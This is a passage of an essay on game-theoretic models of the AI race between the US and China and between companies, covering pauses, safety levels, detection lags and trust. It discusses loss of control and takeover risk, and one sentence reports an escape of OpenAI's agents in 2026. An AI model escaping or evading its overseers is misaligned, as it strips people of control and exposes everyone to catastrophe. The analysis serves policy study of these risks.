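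The lead may also be too short. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but if America slowed down until China caught up, it would gain only the six to nine months of its lead, and it would have no lead left just as models became most dangerous. To gain more time, America would have to persuade China to slow down too, or lengthen the lead by holding China back. Anthropic prefers to hold China back, arguing that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. This could gain time without making American developers less careful. But it is also an attempt to slow a competitor, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count as one of the two main parts of racing. Beijing is unlikely to see it as a safety measure.

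If the leader slows down, the follower might too. *America First* says that slowing American labs would probably also slow the open models that other countries release, though it calls this idea speculative. The idea is plausible to the extent that followers learn from American models, because they can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. In that case, America could slow by more than its present lead and still be ahead.

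Many safety measures would barely reduce America's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect America's position by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, while America has a tenfold advantage in computing power. The estimate is rough and excludes a unilateral pause, but even if the true effect is several times larger, someone convinced that America must win has little reason to oppose safety testing.

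### Whether the argument defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman identify two assumptions behind racing, accept them, and ask what else follows. One is that the first country to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

They argue that AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved in a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and only if it could overcome nuclear deterrents. A nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack before the system was ready. Even without an attack, a sudden leap would leave very little time to work out how to control the system, and a system able to defeat any army could also defeat that of the country that built it. A controllable superintelligence would still give its operators the same overwhelming advantage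 over their fellow citizens. Winning the race could therefore end the democracy it was meant to save, particularly because the winners would have worked fast and in secret.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

Much of this is right. It is inconsistent to believe both that superintelligence would beat every army on earth and that losing control of it would be manageable. The weaker claim that AI brings a useful but temporary edge justifies keeping up, but not gambling on being first.

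However, the conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Katzke and Futerman show that losing control would be catastrophic and more likely after a sudden leap, but they take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A leader who thought that racing raised the risk from 0.1 percent to 1 percent could accept their reasoning and race anyway. The danger to democracy also matters differently to the two sides. An American president has reason to fear a technology that concentrates power at home, while China's leaders might welcome it, unless they feared that the people running the project would turn on the Party. And in a trust dilemma, racing is still the best response to a rival that races. The argument therefore gives both governments a strong reason to want an agreement, but it does not show that either should hold back alone.

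They are also too relaxed about checking an agreement. They say verification could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a race between both 1, and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. But a state that held back alone would be at its rival's mercy, which they elsewhere call a worst-case scenario, so rating that outcome only one point below a mutual race looks much too mild. If holding back alone were worth −50 and nothing else changed, the state would need to be 86 percent confident that its rival would hold back too. If a mutual race were nearly as disastrous, the figure would fall, but not to 11 percent.

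### Racing to end the uncertainty

In her chapter of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, gives a reason for speed that does not depend on who wins. She argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when governments know that it is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. Faster development would shorten this period. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises.

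She also expects AGI itself to ease tensions. A government could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect the economy, and rivals whose systems produced similar forecasts would misread each other less often. Her argument rests on the assumptions that governments can roughly follow one another's progress through published test results and developers' use of computing power, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away.

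That timescale now looks much too long. In the same collection, Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A shorter wait leaves less to gain by hurrying. Cutting the wait by a third removes seven years of uncertainty if the wait is 21 years but only one if it is three, and safety researchers lose that year too.

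The Cold War parallel also helps her less than it seems to, because accurate knowledge of a rival's weakness can be dangerous too. By September 1961, American satellites had shown that the feared missile gap did not exist, and the Cuban missile crisis came a year later. One common explanation is that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because the Americans now knew how few of his missiles could reach them from Soviet soil.

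Kreps acknowledges that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. A race makes this worse by giving everyone more to hide. Most of the stability she hopes for comes from openness, and governments willing to be that open could have that stability while developing AI more slowly.

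## When mutual restraint is an equilibrium

Openness does not make every race safer. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal model of an AI race, developers could become less careful when they knew more about their rivals, and even when they knew more about themselves. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them and cannot exceed 1.

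Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If enmity is 1, the laggard gets nothing from the leader's success, so it will sacrifice almost any amount of safety to win. The leader can guarantee its lead only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the laggard stops competing sooner because it gains something from a rival's safe success, and the leader can keep its safety at 0.6. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, so it takes full precautions only when its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

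Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2, which means capability differences can matter up to twice as much as cutting corners.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any capability, even its own** | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 33% | 67% |
| **Every team knows every capability** | 42% | 67% |

Teams have reason to skimp on safety when they know they are weak or know they are close to a rival in capability. Extra teams usually add danger because a team with many rivals will probably lose if it is careful, so it gives up less by taking risks. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one, so the winner is less likely to have cut corners.

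The result about information has exceptions too. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities run a 42 percent risk of disaster, against 56 percent if each knows only its own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds more exceptions using a model in which luck also affects who wins. It calls a race decisive if a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, and cut corners drastically when they discover they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. The paper's historical examples include Sputnik, which led Washington to revive a delayed satellite programme, and South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, which set off no race among its rivals. It offers only one case for each combination of gap and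 secrecy, so the examples illustrate the model but don't test it.

### Two states and a choice between racing and pausing

Armstrong's teams can cut safety by small amounts. Two equally capable teams that can see each other will therefore cut it to nothing, since the slightest cut wins the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues let states choose only between racing to superintelligence and pausing, which they consider closer to how governments decide. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. A pausing state is slower but runs no such risk.

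The model has four other quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard, and is zero at parity.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so defeat is worth nothing when W is 1.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled AI. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states.
- σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the more often luck overturns a lead.

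If both states choose the same policy, the frontrunner comes first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Racing against a pausing rival is worth as much as an extra lead of 0.15. With σ at 0.1, it raises a state's chance of coming first at parity from 50 to 82 percent. The table shows the chances of a safe victory and of a catastrophe in that case, from the point of view of one state.

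| | Chance that it wins safely | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 50% | 0% |
| **It races, its rival pauses** | 69.5% | 12.26% |
| **It pauses, its rival races** | 18.2% | 12.26% |
| **Both race** | 42.5% | 15% |

If W is 1, a state that breaks a mutual pause raises its chance of safe victory by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.26 points. It does better to keep the pause if C is above 19.5/12.26, or about 1.6. Racing is more attractive if the rival has already started, because it then raises the chance of safe victory by 24.3 points and the chance of catastrophe by only 2.74 points. In that case, a state will hold back only if C is above about 8.9.

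For any gap, let p be the rival's chance of coming first when both choose the same policy, and let q be the 15 percent risk. A state holds back if its rival does when

C > (W/q) × (1 − e^(−q/σ)) × p − 1

and it holds back even if its rival races when

C > ((1 − q)W/q) × (e^(q/σ) − 1) × p − 1

These thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds", three of which occur at parity. If C is below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in Trust, a stag hunt in which mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable. If C is above 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, where each state holds back whatever the other does.

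Mutual restraint in the Trust world is less precarious when both states fear a catastrophe more, because each needs less confidence that the other will hold back. When C is 2.5, a state should hold back only if it is at least 61 percent confident that its rival will. When C is 5, 20 percent is enough.

The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of coming first if both states choose the same policy. If C is 2.5, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because it can probably win without taking risks. The laggard races because that raises its chance of coming first from 12 to 38 percent. The resulting 5.7 percent risk of catastrophe comes entirely from the laggard.

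A lead therefore makes the laggard harder to restrain, and the value of C at which it will join a pause rises from 1.6 to 3.6. But above 3.6, a mutual pause is the only equilibrium, because the frontrunner pauses regardless and the laggard does best to follow. At parity, the states would need to trust each other until C reached 8.9. A clear lead can thus remove the need for trust, provided that the laggard also fears catastrophe enough. This goes against the common view that a country can safely make an agreement only when it is far enough ahead to survive cheating, or that rivals will agree only as equals.

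The laggard's behaviour is one of the less certain parts of the theory. In this model, even a hopeless laggard races if C is below about 4, because racing multiplies its small chance of winning. With a gap of 0.5 it would still win only 3 percent of the time, so the risk to the world would be about 0.4 percent. Hostility matters more in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to its rival, does not deploy a dangerous technology unless it draws level. For the US and China, then, the size of the lead matters, but so does whether Beijing would see an American victory as a setback or as subjugation.

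### How much the thresholds depend on the assumptions

Modest changes to the assumptions shift the figures of 1.6 and 8.9 substantially. All the thresholds below are for parity.

| Assumption changed | Mutual restraint is stable if C is above | It is the only equilibrium if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| **None (W = 1, σ = 0.1, q = 15%)** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7)** | 0.8 | 5.9 |
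| **More uncertainty (σ = 0.2)** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **Riskier racing (q = 30%)** | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| **Defeat much worse (W = 3)** | 6.8 | 28.6 |

Uncertainty has a large effect because it reduces what racing can achieve. When σ is 0.2, a state at parity that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to only 68 percent. The parameter σ measures how much luck affects the race, because somebody always wins in Roussel and colleagues' formulas, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. It is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. In both models, states are more careful when cutting corners is less likely to decide who wins.

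In the row for riskier racing, doubling the risk makes a mutual pause easier to keep but a race much harder to leave. This happens because the model uses one number for both risk and speed, so a state that accepts twice the risk also gets twice the head start. In reality, risk and speed may not rise together. Some safety tests catch serious problems in a few days, and some reckless shortcuts save hardly any time.

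The 15 percent figure is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The surveys were about advanced AI in general, but the model's figure should be the difference in risk between racing and pausing. If a pausing state also ran a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and its chances of winning stayed the same, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.7.

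The last row concerns a limit that matters to people who fear a Chinese victory. Roussel and colleagues do not let W exceed 1, so a safe defeat is never worth less than zero, however bad a catastrophe may be. A government that expected to lose its independence if defeated might value a safe defeat at −2, which means setting W at 3. It would then race at parity unless C were above 6.8 and join a race already under way unless C were above 28.6.

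But the cap on W is less of a distortion than it first appears, because the payoffs matter only through the ratio (1 + C)/W, which is how much worse catastrophe is than victory divided by how much worse defeat is than victory. At parity, with the original risk and uncertainty, mutual restraint is stable if this ratio is at least 2.6 and is the only equilibrium if it is at least 9.9, whatever the value of W. A leader who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction has a ratio of 1 and will race. Arthur Compton, who would rather have accepted Nazi rule than risk ending mankind, had a very high ratio. Armstrong's enmity is the inverse of this ratio, so allowing C to exceed 1 adds less to the older model than Roussel and colleagues suggest. The new results come mainly from the choice between two fixed policies and from the element of luck.

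Rivals who can each gain an advantage by cutting safety a little have no natural point at which to stop. If they can cheat only by taking on the whole 15 percent risk at once, they have a reason not to. A rule against training models above a certain size may therefore be more stable than a general promise to be careful, even if the promise would demand less.

### A pause that still has a winner

Roussel and colleagues show that slow, perfectly safe development is stable in their model. This is closer to pacing than to the permanent halt that "moratorium" suggests, because a mutual pause still ends with one state building superintelligence safely and the other losing. At parity, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning.

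*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models a real halt. If the risk of catastrophe were 15 percent, neither side would gain by breaking the halt as long as catastrophe were more than 85/15, or about 5.7, times as bad as victory is good. Fear of defeat makes cheating more tempting under Roussel's pause, as it does under the slowdown in the RAND model, but not under a halt. Suppose defeat were five times as bad as victory is good, measuring each outcome against a world without superintelligence. States at parity would then keep to Roussel's pause only if catastrophe were at least about 14.5 times as bad as victory is good.

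The LessWrong essay and Roussel's model both assume that the race ends when somebody wins and that only the winner's AI can escape. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count as well, both sides became less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution but is still slowed by it. In their example with no knowledge of capabilities, giving both sides equal weight at an enmity of 0.9 cuts the level of safety by up to 45 percent. The LessWrong essayist reaches a more hopeful result in a reply to a reader: if a losing AI could still cause a catastrophe, holding back may be the best choice whatever the rival does. Emery-Xu and colleagues average the two sides' safety, so in their model a second project adds no danger merely by existing. If a second project does add danger, staying out of the race removes it.

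### The "suicide region"

David Tan, a finance scholar at Macquarie University, made a much bleaker argument in a January 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. He describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. Nobody would sell a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding, but Tan argues that states will build one if winning would let them dominate the world.

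The mathematics comes from a longer paper. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares what a state gets from deploying AGI first with what it gets from following a rival that does:

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, π is the chance that AGI stays under control, D is the damage from a catastrophe, I is the cost of building the system, and S is the follower's share of the prize. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following, and the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice.

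Suppose AGI costs 1 to build, has a 50 percent chance of staying under control, and would do damage of 20 to each side if it escaped. The follower gets none of AGI's value. A state then prefers leading to following if AGI is worth more than 2, but expects to gain from leading only if it is worth more than 22. The suicide region lies between these values. If AGI is worth 10, leading has an expected value of −6 and following has one of −10, so a rational state would lead even though it expects a loss. Doubling the damage to 40 raises the upper boundary to 42 and leaves the lower one at 2. Tan concludes that a greater danger enlarges the suicide region without deterring anyone. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that does not strike first can hope to avoid the war, so the damage war would do is a reason not to strike.

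The algebra is correct, but the comparison leaves out the case in which neither state deploys and each gets zero, which is better than −6. A state that expects its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium everywhere in the suicide region. The British planners who weighed up the railway to Seistan in 1903 made the same omission. Tan openly assumes that a race is already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Abraham and colleagues ask whether countries will start to accelerate.

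Restoring the missing option turns the example into a stag hunt, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. If both states rush and each is equally likely to be first, each has an expected payoff of −8. A state should then hold back if it is at least 25 percent confident that its rival will. If the damage doubles to 40, the required confidence falls to about 11 percent. Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier to choose, the opposite of Tan's conclusion.

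Tan's argument is stronger when a state cannot trust its rival at all. Even then, the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between leading and following only if the risk is the same whoever deploys and whenever they do it. Tan assumes that AI becomes safer as researchers spend more time on it. If a rival no longer under pressure waited until the risk had fallen from 50 to 20 percent, following would be worth −4, which is better than leading. In Roussel's model, the careful state may still come first. That possibility keeps the risk at 12.26 percent instead of 15, so a high enough C can lead a state to hold back even after its rival has begun to race.

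Hunter Ash, a writer whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes at length, makes a similar argument without the algebra. He argues that a country can own nuclear weapons and never fire them, but building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with, so he thinks deterrence would work only if the chance of doom were well above 50 percent. This difference from nuclear weapons is real, and it makes an unnoticed breach of an agreement very dangerous. But a state would not necessarily want to commit such a breach, since it would risk catastrophe itself.

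Tan's most useful addition concerns states that think they are safer than their rivals. If a government puts the chance that its own AI stays under control at π₁ and its rival's at π₂, it has an extra reason to go first, worth D × (π₁ − π₂). The worse the catastrophe, the stronger this reason. With the figures above, a government that puts its own chance at 50 percent and its rival's at 40 percent would rather lead than follow, even if the prize were worth nothing. Amodei's belief that Chinese projects would take risks that American companies are preventing is an example of this kind of thinking. Two governments can each believe this about the other, but they cannot both be right.

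Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs. A developer could post a bond that it forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. To match the harm to both players, the bond would have to be twice the damage a catastrophe would do to each, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much. A smaller bond would still help. The rivals could also agree in advance to share the prize, and in the example the follower would need about 48 percent of it. A government could require bonds from its own companies, but nobody could collect the money from the United States or China. Sharing the prize would depend on an all-powerful winner keeping its word.

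### The cost that governments perceive

Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race unless it led to measures like these. On Roussel's account, it could slow the race even without them, because it would change how much harm governments believe a loss of control would do, and they act on that belief whether or not it is accurate. The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 partly supports both views. It helped persuade Amodei that AI was moving too fast, but he still opposed American companies slowing down by more than their lead over China.

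Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of racing has been rising. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Later that year, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and by May 2024 ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. This shows that governments took more interest in the danger, but signing a declaration requires little of them. Roussel and colleagues also cite Joe Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs.

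There is less evidence about China, though Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech. Alarm in Washington alone would not be enough for mutual restraint. If the two countries are level and one puts C at 1, it will race, and a rival that puts C at 5 will race too. A rival that puts C at 10 will hold back even though the other country races, which gives the less worried country an 82 percent chance of coming first. A government that learns something frightening about its own AI therefore has a selfish reason to show its rival the evidence.

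## Restraint over time: detection, delay and trust

The United States could answer the Soviet breach of the nuclear test moratorium within two weeks, because Moscow could not hide the explosions. It had little firm evidence to act on about the Soviet biological weapons programme until a defector revealed the programme's scale. The models of Armstrong and Roussel cannot capture the difference between these cases, because each player decides once and cannot react to the others. In a competition that lasts for years, a state tempted to cheat has to consider how soon its rival will notice and what the rival will do.

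### The threat of future racing

Game theorists call the harshest response a *grim trigger*: hold back until the other side races once, then race for ever. Let δ (delta) be what a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. A state that keeps to restraint gets R in every round, while one that cheats gets T once and P from then on. Restraint pays if

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ)

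which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In a prisoner's dilemma where racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3 and mutual racing 2, the right-hand side is one half. Two states can therefore sustain mutual restraint if they care at least half as much about the next round as about this one, although each would race if they played only once.

This assumes that the victim notices after one round. If detection takes k rounds, the cheater collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). With δ at 0.9, the threat still deters a cheater who expects to be caught within six rounds, but not one who expects detection to take seven.

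The threat also fails if both sides know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides race in it whatever has happened before. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players do not always follow this reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the sophisticated subjects who played Flood and Dresher's repeated game did not simply defect throughout. If nobody knows when the game will end, patient enough players can sustain cooperation, a result known as the folk theorem. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because racing in every round is still an equilibrium.

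AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. In the repeated version of the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues let p be the chance that a round passes without AGI. Each country also earns something from ordinary AI progress in such a round: M if both are careful, N if both accelerate, and F if it accelerates alone. As before, A and B are the values of coming first and second, x is a careful country's chance of beating a hasty one, and c is the shared cost of haste. A grim trigger then sustains careful development if

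c + (M − N) × p / (1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − N)

The left side is what a country loses by setting off a race, and the right side is what it gains from one round's head start.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, A was 10, B was 2, x was 0.25 and c was 1. If M is 1, N is 0.5 and F is 1.5, and each country has to choose one pace and stick to it, each does better by accelerating at any value of p. With the grim trigger, careful development is stable as long as p is above one half, meaning that AGI is more likely than not to stay out of reach for another round. A round is the time a country needs to notice a rival's move and answer it. If that time doubled, a p of 0.6 would fall to 0.36, and careful development would no longer be stable, even though the ordinary returns per round would also double.

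Root (2026), also writing for RAND, is more pessimistic about repeated play in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his one-shot model of the United States and China, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other instead. He then adds the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

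Root's result is consistent with the folk theorem, which shows only that cooperation is possible. The textbook version also assumes that every round starts from the same position, but in an AI race, a state that gains an advantage in one round carries it into the next.

### Two companies and a moving safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two companies in which leads persist over time. Each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety line marks how much capability the world can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike at any time, but only while the more advanced company is above the line, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. Restraint in this model means pacing, where both companies move along the line at speed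 g.

The other quantities are:

- α (alpha) is the rate at which a company's profits grow when it develops at full speed.
- β (beta) is the rate at which a rival's development at full speed shrinks them. It is smaller than α.
- λ (lambda) is the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while the leader is above the line.
- r is the rate at which companies discount future profits.

The hazard can also rise with distance above the line, in which case Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant one. With a constant hazard, and measured against today's profits,

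value of pacing together = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

value of racing together = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is how much faster profits grow when both companies race, then racing together is worth more to them than both keeping to the safety line. The companies are then in deadlock. No threat can hold them to the safety line, because the threat is to race and both prefer racing.

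The other cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a leader on the safety line whose rival races regardless. By staying on the line for a while, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard λ. The rival's progress harms the leader equally whether it waits or races, so β drops out. If λ is above this cutoff, the leader gains by waiting, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

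| Hazard | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2 | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| **Between the cutoffs** | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | Above 1 | Pacing only |

A hazard of 0.9 means a 59 percent chance of disaster in each unit of time above the line. With a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing 0.345. Both companies would therefore prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race, much as in a stag hunt.

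A mild response can sustain pacing. The company that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader may wait for it. Then both pace again, with no lasting punishment. As long as companies see each other's progress immediately, this rule supports pacing at every level of risk at which a grim trigger would. This matters because, under a grim trigger, a false alarm would start a permanent race.

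But a leader can't bring about pacing just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company slightly ahead slows until its rival catches up, finds that the rival keeps racing, and then races again. It ends up with 0.340 instead of the 0.345 it would have had by racing all along. That loss of about 1.5 percent seems small for finding out what a rival will do, but in the model a company that already expects its rival to race has no reason to accept it.

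Starting a pause too late is more serious. Capabilities above the line stay dangerous during a pause, so companies that stop remain in danger until safety catches up. With the figures above, two level companies would choose to wait only if catching up took less than about 0.12 time units. The line rises at half their top speed, so safety takes as long to catch up as they spent racing at that speed from the line. Once they have raced for about 0.12 time units, both would rather keep going than pause.

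Faster safety work reduces danger, and it also reduces what a company gains by outrunning the line. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs therefore fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing is now the only equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9. But when risk rises steadily with distance above the line, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

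### How long a breach can stay hidden

Companies can see their rivals' products but not their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a capability and releasing it. Suppose two companies are pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its faster progress first shows in the models it releases L later. By the time its rival can respond in the market, the company that cheated has built a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps for the rest of the race.

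With α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2, r = 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the calculation starts from the day the cheat's first faster model comes out. Its profits then grow at a rate of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 while the rival's released models are still on the safety line. Discounting and the risk of disaster together reduce their value at a rate of 3.9, for a net decline of 2.4. Once the rival races too, profits grow at a rate of only 1 and the net decline is 2.9. The value of cheating is therefore

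(1 − e^(−2.4L)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4L) / 2.9

The first part covers the time before the rival's response and the second part everything after it. Pacing is worth 0.4, so cheating breaks even when

0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^(−2.4L) = 0.4

This gives e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so L is about 0.61. Each company does better to keep pacing if moves become visible sooner than that, and to cheat if they take longer. At that threshold, the cheat's lead makes its profits about 36 percent higher than they would be if its rival had kept level.

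The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard.

| Hazard | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0 |
| **0.6** | 0.09 |
| **0.7** | 0.20 |
| **0.8** | 0.35 |
| **0.9** | 0.61 |
| **0.95** | 0.87 |
| **1 or more** | Any |

At a hazard of 1, the upper cutoff, a company would gain nothing by cheating, even if its rival never found out. Companies that fear disaster this much need no monitoring, as long as they agree about the danger. Monitoring matters most at intermediate hazards, where mutual restraint benefits companies but each would gain more by racing in secret.

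The 0.61 is in the model's time units, not months. If companies discount future profits at 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 makes each unit thirty years long, so a breach could stay hidden for about eighteen years without making cheating worthwhile. If the unit is one year, the limit is about seven months, but a dollar of profit a year from now would be worth only five cents today. Neither case describes an AI company very well. The example shows how to find the limit, but someone would have to measure the five quantities before the result could guide policy.

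Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal research. They mention METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In their model, a company would want to accept such scrutiny if its rival did too, because both earn more when pacing continues.

### When faster news weakens restraint

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join, and he replied, "I think so." In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what happens when nobody can be sure the others will join. In their model, restraint means halting permanently, and two companies race at the same speed until one does. Only pushing the frontier forward creates danger, so the danger disappears once both have stopped. The companies keep the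 profits from what they have already built.

If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, neither races past the point where it would want to stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

Delay weakens this assurance. A company that stops first falls behind its rival and remains exposed to a disaster until the rival notices. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, stopping together is worth 10 times current profits, while racing for ever is worth 1.18 times. The difference is large enough that a company sure of its rival's good sense would stop first even if the rival took almost 15 time units, on average, to notice. If the average delay is longer, both stopping together and racing for ever are equilibria.

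Trust matters much more. Suppose each company thinks the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it sees. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at zero would behave the same way without being irrational. Stopping against such a rival has a payoff of only 0.74, which is 0.44 less than racing on.

The companies can now end the race either by stopping together on an agreed date or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows. With an agreed date, each company is tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other stopped. If confirmation takes 2 time units on average, waiting for it is worth 5.45 against a sensible rival, which is 4.55 less than stopping on time. A company will therefore stop on the date if it thinks its rival is at least about 9 percent likely to be sensible (odds of 0.44 to 4.55). The table gives the confidence needed at other delays.

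| Average delay before a company notices that its rival has stopped | To stop on an agreed date | To stop first |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 7% | 30% |
| **2** | 9% | 17% |
| **1** | 12% | 11% |
| **0.5** | 18% | 8% |

When each company can learn sooner that the other has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because a sensible rival will follow sooner. But each company also loses less by waiting for confirmation that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. An agreed stopping date therefore requires more trust to work.

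Fudenberg and Koh distinguish low, middle and high trust. With low trust, companies are unwilling to stop either first or together, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. With middle trust, they are willing to stop together but not first, so both a joint halt and an endless race are equilibria. With high trust, they are willing to stop first, and the chance that two sensible companies race forever is limited and falls quickly as trust grows.

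A company that sees an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is sensible has middle trust when the average delay is 4 time units. If the delay falls below about 2.3, the company drops into low trust and a joint halt is no longer possible. It reaches high trust only when the delay falls below about 0.56, and even then the improvement may be small. The model guarantees only that the chance of two sensible companies racing for ever is at most 90 percent with a delay of 0.5, and at most 30 percent with instant news.

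In this example, faster detection can prevent a joint halt only within a fairly narrow range, when the companies' confidence in each other is between about 7 and 12 percent. Below that range, an agreed date would not have worked anyway, and above it, companies can halt at any speed of detection, either by agreeing on a date or by one stopping first. These figures are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If companies discounted the future five times as heavily, the range would be about 22 to 36 percent, and two hostile governments might plausibly have that much confidence in each other.

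Instant detection does not replace trust either. In the main example, a company that sees less than about a 5 percent chance that its rival is sensible will never stop first, however quickly the rival would notice that it had stopped.

### Capability, cheating and stopping

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams could become less careful when they knew more about each other's capabilities. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness, because the effect of information depends on what each player learns and what it can do about it. In Armstrong's model, teams set their safety level only once, so a team that learns it is slightly behind can use the information only to take more risk. It cannot wait to see whether its rival slows down, and its rival cannot punish it for speeding up.

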